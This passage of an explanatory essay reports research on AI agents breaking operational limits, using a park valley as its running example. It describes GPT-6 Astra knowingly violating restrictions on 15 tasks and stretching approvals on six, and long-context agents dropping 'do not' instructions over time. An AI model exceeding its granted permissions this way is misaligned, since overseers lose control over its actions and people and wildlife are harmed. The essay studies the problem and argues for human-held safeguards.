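These tasks were also unusually hard, since Li and colleagues kept only those that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. GPT-6 Astra broke a limit at least once on 30 tasks. On 15 of them, it found the relevant restriction and violated it anyway. On six, it treated an existing approval as covering more than it did, and on only one, it failed to find the evidence it needed. So an agent in the valley might read the limit on sheep losses and exceed it, or treat permission to release wolves as permission to shoot elk.

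Long projects may make this worse. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports 4,416 simulated trials with models from seven developers. Over long sessions, the models stopped following instructions not to do something but kept following instructions to do something. In the valley, the agent might keep tending the willows after it stopped observing the limit on sheep losses. The park service could repeat the limit regularly, but making some actions impossible without a person would be safer. For example, a ranger could keep the keys to the wolves' crates.
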